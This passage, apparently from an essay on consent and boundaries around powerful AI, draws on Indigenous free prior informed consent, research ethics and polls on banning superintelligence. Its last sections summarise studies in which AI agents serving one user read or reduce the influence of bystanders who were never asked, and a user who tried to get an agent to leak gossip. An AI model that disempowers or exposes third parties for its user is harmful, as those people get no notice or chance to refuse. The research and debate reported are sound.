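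Cederborg's own proposal is partly similar. He argues that a boundary meant to protect a person from a powerful AI must give that person a say in which preferences about them the AI adopts. Everyone could have such a say without contradiction, since it concerns the AI's goals and not the state of the world. He considers this say necessary but far from sufficient. A commenter on the same post preferred to give up on satisfying everyone and aim for the smallest world government that could prevent catastrophe, with ordinary nations inside it. That resembles Davidad's night watchman, and Gregg would reject it too.

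### Indigenous peoples and the question of a veto

The most developed practice of group consent concerns Indigenous peoples. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) forbids relocating them, or storing hazardous materials on their land, without their free, prior and informed consent. For mines, dams and other projects, it requires states to consult them "in order to obtain" that consent. Governments and Indigenous organisations have argued ever since about whether a state may go ahead if it consults in good faith and the people refuse.

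James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, wrote in 2009 that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples doesn't create a general veto, but that the greater a project's impact on a people, the stronger the presumption that it needs their agreement. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), holding that the state must obtain the Saramaka's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory. Canada's Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2017, when the Ktunaxa Nation opposed a ski resort on land they regard as the home of the Grizzly Bear Spirit. It held that the constitution guaranteed them a process, not a particular result.

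The word "veto" makes the claim sound larger than it is. A veto usually stops other people from doing something among themselves, whereas a people refusing a mine on its own land is closer to Maya refusing to let a robot through her gate. Consultation that can end only in "yes" may be valuable, but a boundary specification shouldn't record it as consent. If a state has strong enough reasons to override a refusal, the specification should record that as an override.

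It can also be hard in practice to identify a group's decision. When a company planned a gas pipeline through Wet'suwet'en territory in British Columbia, several elected band councils signed agreements, but the hereditary chiefs refused. Both claimed to speak for the people. Philippine law defines free and prior informed consent as the consensus of all of a group's members, determined by their own customs. This lets the group choose its own procedure, but an outsider, such as an AI system, still has to find out what that procedure is and whether anyone has corrupted it.

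### Two locks in research

Medical research usually treats the community's permission and the individual's consent as separate requirements. The 2016 international ethical guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences allow for customs that require researchers to approach a community leader first, but the leader's permission can never replace each participant's consent.

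Individual consent can't replace the group's permission. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration findings contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Arizona State University settled the dispute in 2010. Even if every donor had signed a broader consent form, the findings would have affected members who gave no blood.

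Researchers can't require both individual and collective consent when an effect reaches everyone. Before releasing sterile male mosquitoes near a village in Burkina Faso in 2019, the Target Malaria project sought individual consent from people whose homes it would enter to collect insects, and a collective agreement for the release. This division is sensible because the project asked each person about whatever could be done to them separately. In August 2025, the national government ordered the project to stop during a later release, which used a fertile strain without a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread itself through a wild population. The modification in that strain should gradually disappear once releases end, but a gene drive could persist after consent was withdrawn and reach countries that had never been asked.

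### Agreement before superintelligence

Superintelligence would be the extreme case of an effect that nobody can decline. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely, and "strong public buy-in". Davidad similarly says in his list that nations would have to negotiate and agree on the objectives of any plan that relied on such dangerous capabilities, though without forming a single world government.

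In the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. In a YouGov poll in Britain in January 2025, for the campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent favoured banning AI smarter than humans.

The two polls are strong evidence against the claim that the public has tacitly agreed, although campaigning organisations commissioned both and the American figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. Opposite results would have been much weaker evidence of consent, because answering a poll does not authorise anything and Americans and Britons together are about 5 per cent of the world's population.

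The statement doesn't specify how much support would be enough. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning implies a very high threshold, since people who are wrongly overruled could lose everything. Opponents can reply that waiting also overrules people, including patients who might die for want of a cure. That loss is real, but the boundary view treats the two cases differently because withholding a cure doesn't cross the patient's boundary, while an uncontrolled superintelligence might cross everyone's.

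### Bystanders to other people's agents

Small groups without any decision procedure face the same problem every day. When Maya lets her assistant read her messages, it also reads what her friends wrote. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a paper about a popular AI agent, calls this "asymmetric consent". For example, an employee acting within their own permissions connects the agent to a shared workspace, and the agent begins combining the comments and schedules of colleagues who may not know it is there.

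Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, showed that an agent can harm bystanders without malfunctioning and without anyone intending harm. They placed a user, an assistant and a bystander in simple simulated grids. The assistant tried to benefit the user, and in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated grids it reduced the bystander's ability to influence what happened next. The share varied with the assistant's goal, its abilities and the layout of the grids. These are toy worlds, so the percentages don't measure how often real assistants do this.

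Bystanders also have little chance to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined documents and other artifacts concerning AI agents and found 30 in which effects on third parties were clearly visible. The people affected rarely received notice or a way to challenge the action. Some existing protections seek confirmation from the user when they should seek it from the bystander. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, describes a headset system that crops its camera images to reduce what they expose, then asks the user to confirm the upload.

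Singh holds that ideally everyone whom an action might harm should consent to it. Getting everyone's consent is easy for a photograph of four friends, but if an email account has 500 correspondents, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all agree is about 0.7 per cent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* calls for protocols that groups could use to negotiate consent, but leaves open whose consent should govern effects on bystanders.

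But most of these effects, unlike fluoride in the water, can be limited to some people and not others. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate particular people, suggests that messaging platforms should notify the other person in a conversation, honour a refusal for that conversation and allow them to withdraw access later. Maya's assistant could then read the messages of friends who don't mind and skip the rest, so one friend's refusal would be respected without blocking access to the whole account.

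Group chats are harder to divide, because a summary that omits one person's messages may make no sense. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes how one of its authors added a personalised agent called Liv to group chats, sometimes after asking each member and sometimes without asking anyone. Members who had agreed to Liv's presence had not thereby agreed to what it did with their messages. One person tested Liv by trying to get it to leak gossip, and trusted it more when it refused. In a chat of five people where three have brought their own agents, each member would have to test three agents, and test again whenever someone changed their agent's settings.
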